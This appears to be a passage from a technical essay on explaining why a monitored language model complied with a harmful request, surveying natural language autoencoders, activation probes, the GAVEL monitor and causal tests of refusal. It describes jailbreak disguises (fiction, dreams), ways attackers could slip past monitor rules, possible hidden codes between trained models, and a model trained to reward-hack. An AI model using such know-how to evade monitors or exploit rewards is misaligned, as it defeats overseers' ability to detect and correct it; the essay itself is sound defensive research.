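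The operator needs only the first three steps to get an explanation. The fourth is for training the NLA and measuring how much of h the text preserves. The verbalizer samples its words partly at random, so a second run on the same activation gives a different text.

The explanations mix apt observations with strange ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and applied the NLA at the line break. The explanation described humorous verse that would probably end with "rabbit", and the model then wrote "a starving rabbit". But the explanation also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. The Anthropic team therefore reads explanations for their themes and puts little weight on individual details.

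### The warm start

The verbalizer and reconstructor don't train well if both start as plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word embedding, so it writes nonsense, from which the reconstructor can learn nothing useful. Pan and colleagues had given the same mismatch as the reason patching is unreliable without training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, save the activation of the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

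The instructions for these summaries tell Opus to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases into the explanations. An NLA therefore starts out imitating Opus's guesses, made from the text alone, about what another model might be computing. The style of those guesses persists through the rest of training. If an explanation of the lock request included "the model is weighing safety against helpfulness", that phrase might come as much from Opus as from the activation.

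To limit the bias, they made the summaries mostly from web-like text, which has no assistant character whose motives Opus could speculate about. About 95% of the text they used to train the Claude NLAs was web-like, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. Requests that a model might refuse can therefore have made up only a small part of the training text.

### What the training rewards

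After the warm start, the two models train together to minimize the reconstruction error

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The expression ‖h − AR(z)‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. E is the average over many activations and the texts sampled for them.

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression. The text z is the input, h is the target, and each training step adjusts the weights to bring AR(z) slightly closer to h.

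The verbalizer can't learn in the same way because its output consists of separate words, and words can't shift by a small amount towards a better answer. Training can only make some texts more probable and others less, which is a job for reinforcement learning. The reward for a text is the negative of its error:

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample several texts for the same activation and compare their rewards. If the reward were simply the negative of the error, three texts with errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would have rewards of −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5. The average would be −0.4, so training would make the first text more probable and the third less. The actual reward is the negative logarithm of the error, which ranks the texts in the same order. Informal tests suggested that dropping the logarithm would slow training but give clearer writing at the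 same reconstruction quality.

A second term, the KL penalty β × D(verbalizer ‖ warm-started verbalizer), keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-started version. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows if the verbalizer favours strings of characters that the warm-started version would hardly ever have produced, even if those strings help the reconstructor.

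### How much of the activation the text preserves

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares the reconstruction error with the error of a system that ignores the text and always returns the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than returning the average activation. For example, the reconstructor might estimate the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9).

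- For the first activation, the differences are 0.1 and −0.2. Their squares add up to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The second activation gives the same sum, so the average error is 0.05.
- The average activation is (0.5, 0.5). Its squared distance from either activation is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.
- The FVE is 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.9.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes several times as much training as the last. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

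An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstructions capture 70% of the variation among activations, averaged over a large body of text. It does not mean that 70% of the sentences are true. The reason for a model's compliance could lie in the missing 30%. An activation from an unusual jailbreak may also be reconstructed much worse than average, which the operator can check by computing the error for that activation.

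Scores from different projects are also hard to compare. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, the documentation of an independently trained NLA, states that a different baseline would raise that NLA's FVE by about 10 percentage points.

### Why nothing in the objective rewards truth

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the reconstruction error does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The readable English therefore comes from the warm start and the KL penalty, neither of which rewards truth.

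Suppose the verbalizer produces two candidate texts for the lock request, one ending with "the model sees no danger in the request" and the other with "the model recognises a burglary". The verbalizer's reward depends only on how close the reconstructor gets to h from each text. If the false ending gets it closer, perhaps because the reconstructor has come to associate that ending with activations from crime fiction, training makes the false ending more probable.

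Chalnev independently developed much the same method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* and ran into this problem. The method trained two adapters for Qwen3-8B, one to describe a middle-layer activation in up to 128 tokens and another to turn the text back into an activation. For the warm-up, Chalnev used data from Pan and colleagues and a text-prediction task instead of Claude's summaries. The descriptions usually got the topic right and the details wrong. For a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

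To test whether the descriptions were specific, Chalnev generated one for each of 1,000 activations, turned each description back into an activation and looked for the nearest original. The nearest original was the right one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev takes this mostly as confirmation that the round trip works, "not that the descriptions are good". Other tests support this interpretation. In the table, GPT-5 used the description of a text's last activation to answer a yes/no question about the text, while a linear probe used the activation itself.

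| Property of the text | Linear probe | GPT-5 with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person described | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The result for language was no better than guessing, but it rose to 78.5% when Chalnev added multilingual text to the training data. The results for arithmetic were worse. In 50 attempts, descriptions of the activation at the end of an unfinished sum with a two-digit answer never contained the right answer, although a linear probe could read the answer's first digit from the same activation every time.

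Chalnev's NLA was small and trained only briefly. The average cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction was about 0.8. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 × (1 − cosine), so a cosine of 0.8 means an error of 0.4 and an FVE of at most 0.6. The finished Claude NLAs reconstruct at least that well, and most do better. But better reconstruction wouldn't remove the underlying problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites the retrieval result as the earliest evidence that reconstruction can identify an activation without describing it.

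Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, turn this into a general objection. They argue that most interpretability work tests an explanation independently, by changing something inside the model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. An NLA's explanation passes if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it, but the reconstructor was trained on the same verbalizer's texts. An explanation can therefore contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

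The objection is right about the objective, but it doesn't show that the explanations are mostly false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from an explanation harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, so truth seems to help. The effect was too noisy to show which claims in a single explanation were true.

One remedy, tested in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), is to add a judge that rewards verifiably true claims and penalizes verifiably false ones. Using the judge throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges, but using it only for a final 50 training steps substantially raised the share of accurate claims with little loss elsewhere. However, the judge can check only claims about the text, so it cannot check whether the model "recognises a burglary", which is what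 the operator cares about.

### Tests for a hidden code

Two models that train together could also develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might learn to start its second paragraph with "The" whenever the activation came from a legal document. The reconstructor could use this signal, but a human reader would see only ordinary English and miss that information.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French before the reconstructor received them. If a code depended on exact words or their order, these edits should have sharply reduced the FVE. The FVE fell only slightly, and the gap between the original and edited explanations did not widen during training, which is good evidence against a code of this simple kind.

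Two other edits, condensing the explanation to two or three sentences and removing contradictions, lowered the FVE substantially, and the loss may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard both losses as expected, since these edits remove information as well as changing the wording. That seems enough to explain the loss from condensing. The loss from removing contradictions is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the reconstructor was getting useful information from claims that could not all be true. For example, an explanation might call the lock request both a short story and a training manual for locksmiths. That might lead to a good reconstruction because the activation resembles those of both, but an operator wouldn't know which description to believe.

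These tests also can't detect information carried by false content. A French translation would still mention Sarah and her marbles, and the reconstructor could use those details to identify the activation.

The writing got steadily worse over training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't find this surprising, since they never rewarded good writing. A developer who wants explanations that an operator can follow may have to stop training before the reconstruction is as good as it could be.

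### Whether more training makes the explanations more informative

Since the objective doesn't require explanations to be informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to check separately whether training made them informative. They used five evaluations designed so that they knew what information the activation should contain. A language model had to work out the answer from the explanation. The team ran the evaluations on NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at several points in training.

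In one of them, according to Bazzani and Mossing, the target model worked through about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a small black square always marked the correct option or always marked a wrong one, and the explanation had to reveal which. Another, Safety Sandbagging, is closer to the problem of explaining compliance. In a version adapted for oracles, one question was "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The explanations also revealed traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the conversation only implied.

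Scores rose during training on all five evaluations for all three models, but some of the gains were small. On a set of classification tasks, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so the explanations already contained most of the relevant information after the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the remaining information may be missing from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. They also expect a language model given the full conversation to do well on all five evaluations. The evaluations are therefore useful for comparing different NLAs, or versions of one NLA from different points in training, but they can't establish that an NLA reveals anything the conversation doesn't.

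FVE poorly predicted how the three NLAs compared on the evaluations. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five evaluations, although differences between the target models could explain this.

Another experiment raises doubts about how much the reinforcement learning adds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalizers from four points in training and turned each into an oracle. All of them beat an oracle trained from a plain copy of Opus, but those with more reinforcement learning were not consistently better than the one with only the warm start. Oracles first trained to predict the preceding text were often just as good and took less compute to train.

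Bazzani and Mossing followed this up with NLAs for Qwen3-8B, using a wider set of tests. Averaged over 12 training runs, every score rose steeply in the first 100 of 500 steps. After that the scores diverged, even though reconstruction kept improving.

- Scores for finding the secret word in a game of Taboo, and for naming a concept that the experimenters had added to the activations, kept rising for most of the training.
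- Scores for naming a technique the model might have used on a maths problem, and for dating a passage from an old book, declined.
- Scores for estimating the age of a blog's author, and for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, stayed flat.

The test with the misleading hint is the most relevant to compliance, because it checks whether an explanation shows why the model answered as it did. The target model saw 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If it got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing reran the model without the hint to see whether the hint had caused the error. A judge then had to reach the same verdict from the explanation alone. The original multiple-choice test concerned a fact about the text, which options were marked, whereas this one concerns what the model would have done without the hint.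 Neither longer training nor any of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method improved the score, and they suspect the activation may contain little information of this kind.

They also suggest that some scores may have declined because the text has limited space, so information that helps reconstruction more may displace information that helps it less, even if an auditor would find the displaced information more useful. If so, a higher FVE alone is no reason to expect better explanations, and a developer should choose when to stop training based on tests that resemble her own problem.

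### What depends on the layer

An NLA normally receives an activation from one layer, so it can miss information that is easier to find at another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, which scores answers during training. The exploits included odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned reward-model flaws as the common reason for these habits. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned individual habits but never that reason.

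If compliance works in a similar way, an NLA at a late layer might describe the answer the model is about to give, while the reason for giving it would show up only at an earlier layer. Nobody has tested this for harmful requests.

An NLA can sometimes decode activations from a layer it wasn't trained on. Bazzani and Mossing found that for six of the Taboo words, their standard NLA, trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, recovered the secret more reliably when given an activation from an early layer. They then trained a version that receives the activations of layers 8 to 35 at once but reconstructs only layer 24. It was better at recovering those early-layer secrets and did about as well as the standard version, or better, on the other tests.

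The layer also matters when an operator combines an NLA with a probe. The NLA that Anthropic's team released for Llama-3.3-70B uses layer 53, but McKenzie and colleagues' probes use layer 31 of the same model. If one of those probes raised an alarm, the released NLA would describe a different activation from the one that triggered the alarm. The operator would do better to train a second probe at layer 53, so that the score and the text come from the same activation.

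### Released models

*NLA Models*, kitft's collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains pairs of verbalizers and reconstructors for Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and smaller models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability tools, has a browser demonstration. When training the open-model NLAs with reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took half the activations from chat conversations, a much larger share than for the Claude NLAs, so the open-model NLAs may suit user requests better. In *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, kitft reports an FVE of 0.752 for the Qwen2.5-7B pair, but this was measured on its training data.

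Others have trained NLAs with public code. ceselder reports in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* that the FVE rose from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps of reinforcement learning.

A company that has fine-tuned an open model may not need to train an NLA from scratch. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that an NLA trained for the original model lost little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same impression with Claude. The company should still measure the FVE on harmful requests to its own version before relying on the original model's NLA for alerts, because fine-tuning may have changed the activations relevant to refusal.

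## Building the explanation from named, separately tested detectors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLA training does not explicitly reward true statements, and an oracle can answer confidently about something it has learned to ignore. A different approach is to replace free prose with an explanation built from separately tested parts. For the lock request, the result might be only a short list: break-in, detected; fiction, detected; user is a locksmith, not detected. Each entry comes from its own detector, usually a named probe.

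The main advantage is that each entry can have its own error rate. A developer can run the break-in detector on a thousand labelled conversations, including near misses such as a tenant locked out of her own flat, and find that it fires wrongly on, say, 2% of the harmless ones. That figure is a reasonable guide to the next alert if the conversation resembles those in the test. A sentence from an NLA has no such error rate, because the verbalizer may never have produced it before.

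A negative entry is informative too, unlike an omission from an NLA's text. If the detector catches 95% of known break-ins and doesn't fire on the lock request, the model probably isn't representing a break-in in the usual way. The entries also mean the same thing every time, so a company can count them. If 60 of last month's 100 alerts involved fiction, the company knows where to start retraining. An operator choosing among a handful of repairs may get more use from a few reliable distinctions than from several paragraphs she can't check.

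### How GAVEL combines small detectors into rules

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built on this principle. It detects small "cognitive elements" in the model's activations, such as making a threat or discussing taxation, and combines them with logical rules. The approach comes from cybersecurity, where organisations share written rules for recognising attacks.

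1. She chooses the elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues used 23, covering instructions to the user (such as "buy" or "click"), tasks the model is carrying out, ways it is behaving, and topics.
2. For each element, she collects a few hundred short texts. One of the examples for threats is "You will regret this unless you pay me."
3. She asks the target model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and saves activations from the tokens it writes.
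4. She trains a small classifier on these activations. For every token, it outputs a separate probability for each element, so several elements can be present at once.
5. When the model is in use, the software keeps a list of the elements that have appeared in the conversation so far and checks the list against her rules.

The activations in step 3 come from attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. In Rozenfeld and colleagues' tests, detectors trained on attention outputs caught 95.5% of cases on average, compared with 82.3% for detectors trained on the outputs of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

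One of their rules, written in GAVEL's format, is:

`refuse if task:create_content AND topic:electoral_politics`

A company could use this rule to stop its chatbot from writing campaign material. The rule should not trigger on a birthday poem, which has only the first element, or on a question about how votes are counted, which has only the second. Rules can also use OR and NOT.

When a rule fires, the operator can see the rule, the elements that satisfied it and the tokens where each element appeared. In a simulated tax scam, for example, the display marked tokens for "build trust", "taxation" and "personal information". It did this in English, Spanish and Mandarin, although all the training texts were in English.

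This explains exactly why the alarm went off, but it is a much weaker explanation of why the model complied. GAVEL also works on the tokens the model writes, so its alarm may go off only after a harmful answer has begun. None of the 23 elements covers a fictional frame, the model's representation of who the user is, or its representation of the conversation as a possible test. An operator would have to add those elements for GAVEL to explain the lock alert. Rozenfeld and colleagues released a tool that automates much of this, using a language model to write the elements, rules and example texts from a description.

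### GAVEL's accuracy and false alarms

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each kind, they had GPT-4.1 write 150 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, and they used 50 of the misuse conversations to set the thresholds. For racism, for example, the harmless conversations included questions about the culture or history of an ethnic group. The table gives averages over the nine kinds, with Mistral-7B as the target model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse conversations that a method flags and the share of harmless conversations that it lets through.

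| Method | What it reads | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Activations | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| A classifier trained on whole misuse categories | Activations | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4, Meta's moderation model | Text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Text | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The comparison with the category classifier is the most useful because the classifier also reads activations but has no separate elements. The classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none. GAVEL's averages imply that it caught about 92% of the misuse and that, with five harmless conversations for every harmful one, about 98% of its alarms were correct.

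GAVEL did less well on ordinary conversations. Its false positive rate was 0.8% on DialogueSum, a set of everyday dialogues, but 8.8% on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is misuse, 10,000 conversations like those in UltraChat would contain 10 real cases, and GAVEL would raise about 9 correct alarms and 880 false ones. The harmless conversations in the main test may have been easier to classify than they look, because GPT-4.1 wrote both them and the detectors' training texts. An operator could at least see which element had caused each false alarm and repair that one detector.

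Rozenfeld and colleagues also compared GAVEL with GPT-4, which was told what to look for in each conversation. The two did about equally well on plain misuse. When the researchers mixed harmless chatter in with the harmful content, GPT-4 caught only 12% of the conversations that fed delusions and 15% of the election propaganda, while GAVEL caught over 85% in every category.

### Checking a written explanation one value at a time

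Separate detectors can also check explanations written in free prose. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this with artificial texts made by filling the slots of a fixed template, so their content is known exactly. An invented example of such a template is "Ana bought a [colour] [object] in [town]". A verbalizer trained like an NLA wrote an explanation that gave a value for every slot. Dingeto then checked each value with a probe for that slot, freshly trained on the target model's activations.

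Suppose the verbalizer writes "blue lamp". If the colour probe gives "red" a probability of 0.97, the check flags "blue" as false. If the probe gives "red" only 0.6, the check abstains, because Dingeto required a probability above 0.9.

With a normally trained target model, every flag was correct, but the check caught only 27 of 733 claims about content the activation could hold. An activation can't hold a slot that comes after its own token in the text. Most of the claims concerned slots that the probes couldn't read with enough confidence. The check could verify 37% of the claims about the chosen content.

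Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model itself, so that a probe can read the chosen content. The developer attaches small linear classifiers, or heads, to one layer and adds their errors to the model's usual training loss:

L = L_text + w × L_heads

L_text measures how badly the model predicts text, L_heads measures how badly the heads recover the chosen content, and w is the weight on L_heads. Since training changes the model as well as the heads, the model learns to keep this content in a form that a linear classifier can read. The model and its heads might adapt to each other in a way that no other probe could use, so Dingeto measured the result only with new probes.

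The new probes read the chosen slots perfectly in all five training runs, and the model predicted text almost as well as before. In the one run where Dingeto tested the claim check, coverage rose to 100%. A new verbalizer trained on this model no longer made false claims about content the activation could hold.

### Why Dingeto trusts the probe over the prose

The prose improved much less when Dingeto moved to Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. The chosen content was now a list of 64 words, and the probes had to detect which of them had occurred in the preceding passage. The extra training raised the probes' AUROC from between 0.77 and 0.80 to between 0.97 and 0.99. It raised the share of the verbalizer's stated words that had really occurred from 6% to 44%, so most were still wrong.

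The activation therefore contained information that the verbalizer failed to put into words. When Dingeto set a probe to find the same share of the words as the verbalizer, about 80% of the probe's answers were correct, compared with 44% to 63% for different versions of the verbalizer. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for true statements closed the gap.

The other reason to prefer the probe is that editing the explanation can't change its reading. Dingeto replaced true words with false ones, choosing the replacements that would most easily get past the reconstructor. The probe still separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but on the model without the extra training it reached only 0.51, no better than guessing. So a probe protects against such edits only if the activation holds the content in a form the probe can read.

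The specially trained model had an advantage over the ordinary one only on the words Dingeto had chosen. Further training without the heads removed the effect within a few hundred steps. Altering the stored content barely changed what the model did, so a claim can pass this check and still have nothing to do with the answer.

The lock request is also harder because "The model takes this user for a locksmith" describes the model's judgement, and nobody has the right answers to train on. Dingeto's targets were all facts about the text, which anyone can label. A developer could label requests as burglaries and train the model to keep that label readable by a probe. But the probe might then detect a fact that the training had put there, while the model might act on some other judgement.

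### Answering questions through a list of concepts

GAVEL and Dingeto's check both depend on a person choosing what to look for. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, let training find the concepts and kept the freedom to ask any question. Their system has an encoder, which turns each token's activation into a short list of concepts, and a decoder, which answers questions using only those lists. The decoder is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, like an activation oracle. The encoder computes

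a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

where a is the activation. Multiplying it by W_enc and adding b gives a score for each of 32,768 concepts, just as a probe gives a score for one property. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero. W_emb then turns the result into a vector that the decoder can process. The encoder never receives the question and the decoder never receives the original activation, so anything the decoder learns about the target model's state has to pass through the listed concepts, and an operator can look them up.

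In the first stage of training, which uses web text, the encoder receives activations from the middle of a passage and the decoder learns to predict how the passage continues. The decoder is then trained to answer questions about what the target model has assumed about a user. The concepts have no names until after training, when a language model reads the texts where each one is strongest and writes a description.

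Huang and colleagues tested the system on jailbreaks that had worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They put 50 harmful requests into three kinds of disguise, gave the decoder activations from the prompt but not from the answer, and asked questions such as "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder's answers revealed the harmful action about half the time. No other method exceeded 30%, including asking the target model itself. Such an answer is close to what an operator needs when a compliance probe fires, but these rates come from the best of three wordings for each method and jailbreak.

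However, the list of 16 concepts evidently left out much of what the decoder could have used. For the most complicated disguise, the success rate more than tripled when the decoder was given the full activation instead of the list.

Huang and colleagues also show how an operator might check a surprising answer from the decoder against the concepts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 50 plainly harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When the decoder was asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. The description came from a separate process, so Huang and colleagues treat the agreement as independent evidence that the model represents legal concerns.

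That evidence is fairly weak. The same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for reasons unrelated to law. It would help to know how often the concept is active on harmless requests. Huang and colleagues had better evidence in a second case, where the same model wrongly judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates and times in about 30% of its answers, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90% of cases. An earlier experiment they cite corrected this kind of error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

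### Single neurons as ready-made detectors

A language model's own neurons might provide detectors that need no training. A neuron is a unit inside the MLP that computes one number for each token, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting neurons one by one, because many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model can label these features too. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, such a dictionary identified the right concept more often than their own encoder did.

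Some researchers continued to work with neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified about 5% of neurons as especially important for safe behaviour and used them to predict unsafe outputs before the model wrote them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions based on neurons can be as sparse as those that use a learned dictionary.

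Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed to the output, without using labelled examples. These neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but were usually weaker than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They may therefore be most useful for checking a new suspicion. An operator who wonders whether the model interpreted the lock request as part of a locksmith's exam could look for a suitable neuron straight away and train a probe later.

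Neuron labels are improving. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. From a description alone, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which is a much easier test than distinguishing a break-in from a tenant who has lost her keys. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

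Researchers disagree about how many neurons have a single meaning. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most do, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his preliminary estimate of about 90% for Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative ends separately. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that this definition of a single meaning is too loose. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. This matters for explaining an alert because a correct label may describe only one of a neuron's roles.

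### Reasons nobody foresaw

Like any set of probes, a fixed list of detectors can't cover reasons nobody thought of, and it could also mislead an operator. If the model was about to comply with the lock request because of its length, the fiction detector would still fire, since the request is a story. The operator might then blame the fictional frame because it was the only plausible reason on the list.

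An attacker could exploit the same gap by getting harmful help without activating the elements in the rules. Rozenfeld and colleagues think this would be difficult because, for example, a tax scam without threats is much less effective. They leave testing this to future work.

They also address the complaint that logical rules are too restrictive for what goes on in a neural network. They answer that a safety monitor *should* have an exact definition of a violation that others can inspect, and that automation and sharing can keep the vocabulary growing. This is a good defence of the rules as a policy, but it is less convincing for explanation, because the operator wants to know what happened whether or not anyone had defined it.

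The operator can spot some gaps in the list. If the compliance probe fires but no named detector does, the operator can log the alert as unexplained and turn to an oracle or an NLA for ideas. Any idea that comes up repeatedly can become a new detector with its own test. Dingeto describes a similar division of labour: "The verbalizer proposes and the probe verifies." But this doesn't help when a listed element is present and the real reason is something else.

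### Labels that misdescribe their detectors

A learned dictionary with tens of thousands of concepts should have fewer gaps, but its labels are less reliable. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the decoder had to predict whether the target model assumed the user was a man, and the relevant concepts were labeled as references to the names "Jeff" and "Luis". An operator who read those labels literally would think the conversation mentioned these people.

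The label may also describe when a detector fires but omit what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The neuron's automated description doesn't mention "John".

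Detectors that people choose and name can have the same problem. The high-stakes probe, for example, depended on the word "emergency". GAVEL's detectors learn from a model that is revising a text with a concept in mind, so its threat detector might also respond when a model is only discussing a threat.

Defenders of this approach can reply that a label has one definite meaning, so a developer can test it. She can collect cases that distinguish the label from its likely substitutes, such as break-ins in stories, stories without break-ins, and lockouts that involve no crime, and measure the detector on each. She has to repeat the test whenever the model changes. Dingeto found that the performance of probes fitted to a model at one point in training fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further steps. The model still contained the information, and a simple linear correction restored the probes,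 but without it their readings would have been almost worthless.

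## Finding the internal cause of the compliance

An oracle, an NLA and a list of named detectors all describe what the target model's activations contain. On a fourth view, no such description can answer the operator's question, because the operator is asking for a cause. When the probe fires on the lock request, the activations may represent a burglary, a short story, an absent neighbour, a polite user and the fact that the text is in English. A verbalizer could report all five correctly, though perhaps only one of them affects the model's answer.

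The argument is strongest when the operator wants to fix something. A repair changes one factor in the hope of changing the behaviour, so to choose a good one, she needs to know what the model would have done if that factor had been different. A true description that leaves this out can still lead her to a useless repair.

### How to test a causal claim

To test an explanation, experimenters change the factor it names inside the model, leave the rest alone, and see whether the model refuses instead of complying. They can do this by steering or by activation patching, in which they copy an activation, or just its value along one direction, from a run of the model on a different prompt.

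Steering is easier, but strong steering can cause behaviour that has little to do with how the model normally works. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One of the model's published features is active when a question concerns a person or thing the model doesn't know. Strong steering with this feature makes the model decline to answer nearly all such questions. But when Che and Li set the feature to values it takes on real prompts, the share of questions the model declined barely changed. Setting a refusal direction to its natural values did change behaviour, so their method could detect an effect where there was one.

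They propose three tests that use only natural values. Suppose a model complies with a set of requests 90% of the time when they are framed as stories and 10% of the time when they are stated plainly, a difference of 80 points. Suppose also that someone has found a direction that seems to encode fiction.

- Installation copies the direction's value from the story into the plain request. If compliance rises from 10% to 30%, the direction reproduces 20/80, or 0.25, of the difference.
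- Removal copies the value from the plain request into the story. If compliance falls from 90% to 34%, removal eliminates 56/80, or 0.7, of the difference.
- Downstream rescue starts with an edit in an early layer that disturbs both the direction and the behaviour, and then restores only the direction in a later layer. If the edit lowers compliance from 90% to 40% and the restoration brings it back to 65%, the rescue reverses half of the damage.

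Installation measures how far adding the factor is enough to produce the behaviour. Removal and rescue measure how much the model uses the factor, and Che and Li take the larger of the two scores. A low removal score alone is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the factor, because another part of the model may carry the same information and compensate for the removal.

An accurate description doesn't predict the result of such tests. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two features that both seem to be about the colour green but promote or suppress completely different features later in the model. Changing a property can also have little effect at the layers where it is easiest to read. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaced the part of the activation typical of harmful prompts with the part typical of harmless ones. At one middle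 layer of each of two models, this changed the outcome for about nine in ten of 32 harmful prompts. At the layers where harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to tell apart, it changed about a fifth of outcomes or fewer. A developer who chooses a layer because her probe is most accurate there may therefore be reading the model's state where it has little influence on the answer.

### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

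*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that a model represents how harmful a request is separately from whether to refuse it. For some years, many researchers had used a single "refusal direction" to measure how harmful a model considered a request. The study used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the fixed markers that the software adds after every request to signal the model's turn.

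They looked at cases where the model got it wrong, either by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. At the last token of the request, the activations of harmful requests resembled one another whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the last marker, the activations grouped mainly by refusal and compliance instead. Zhao and colleagues turned this into two scores. The harmfulness score is

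Δ_harm = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

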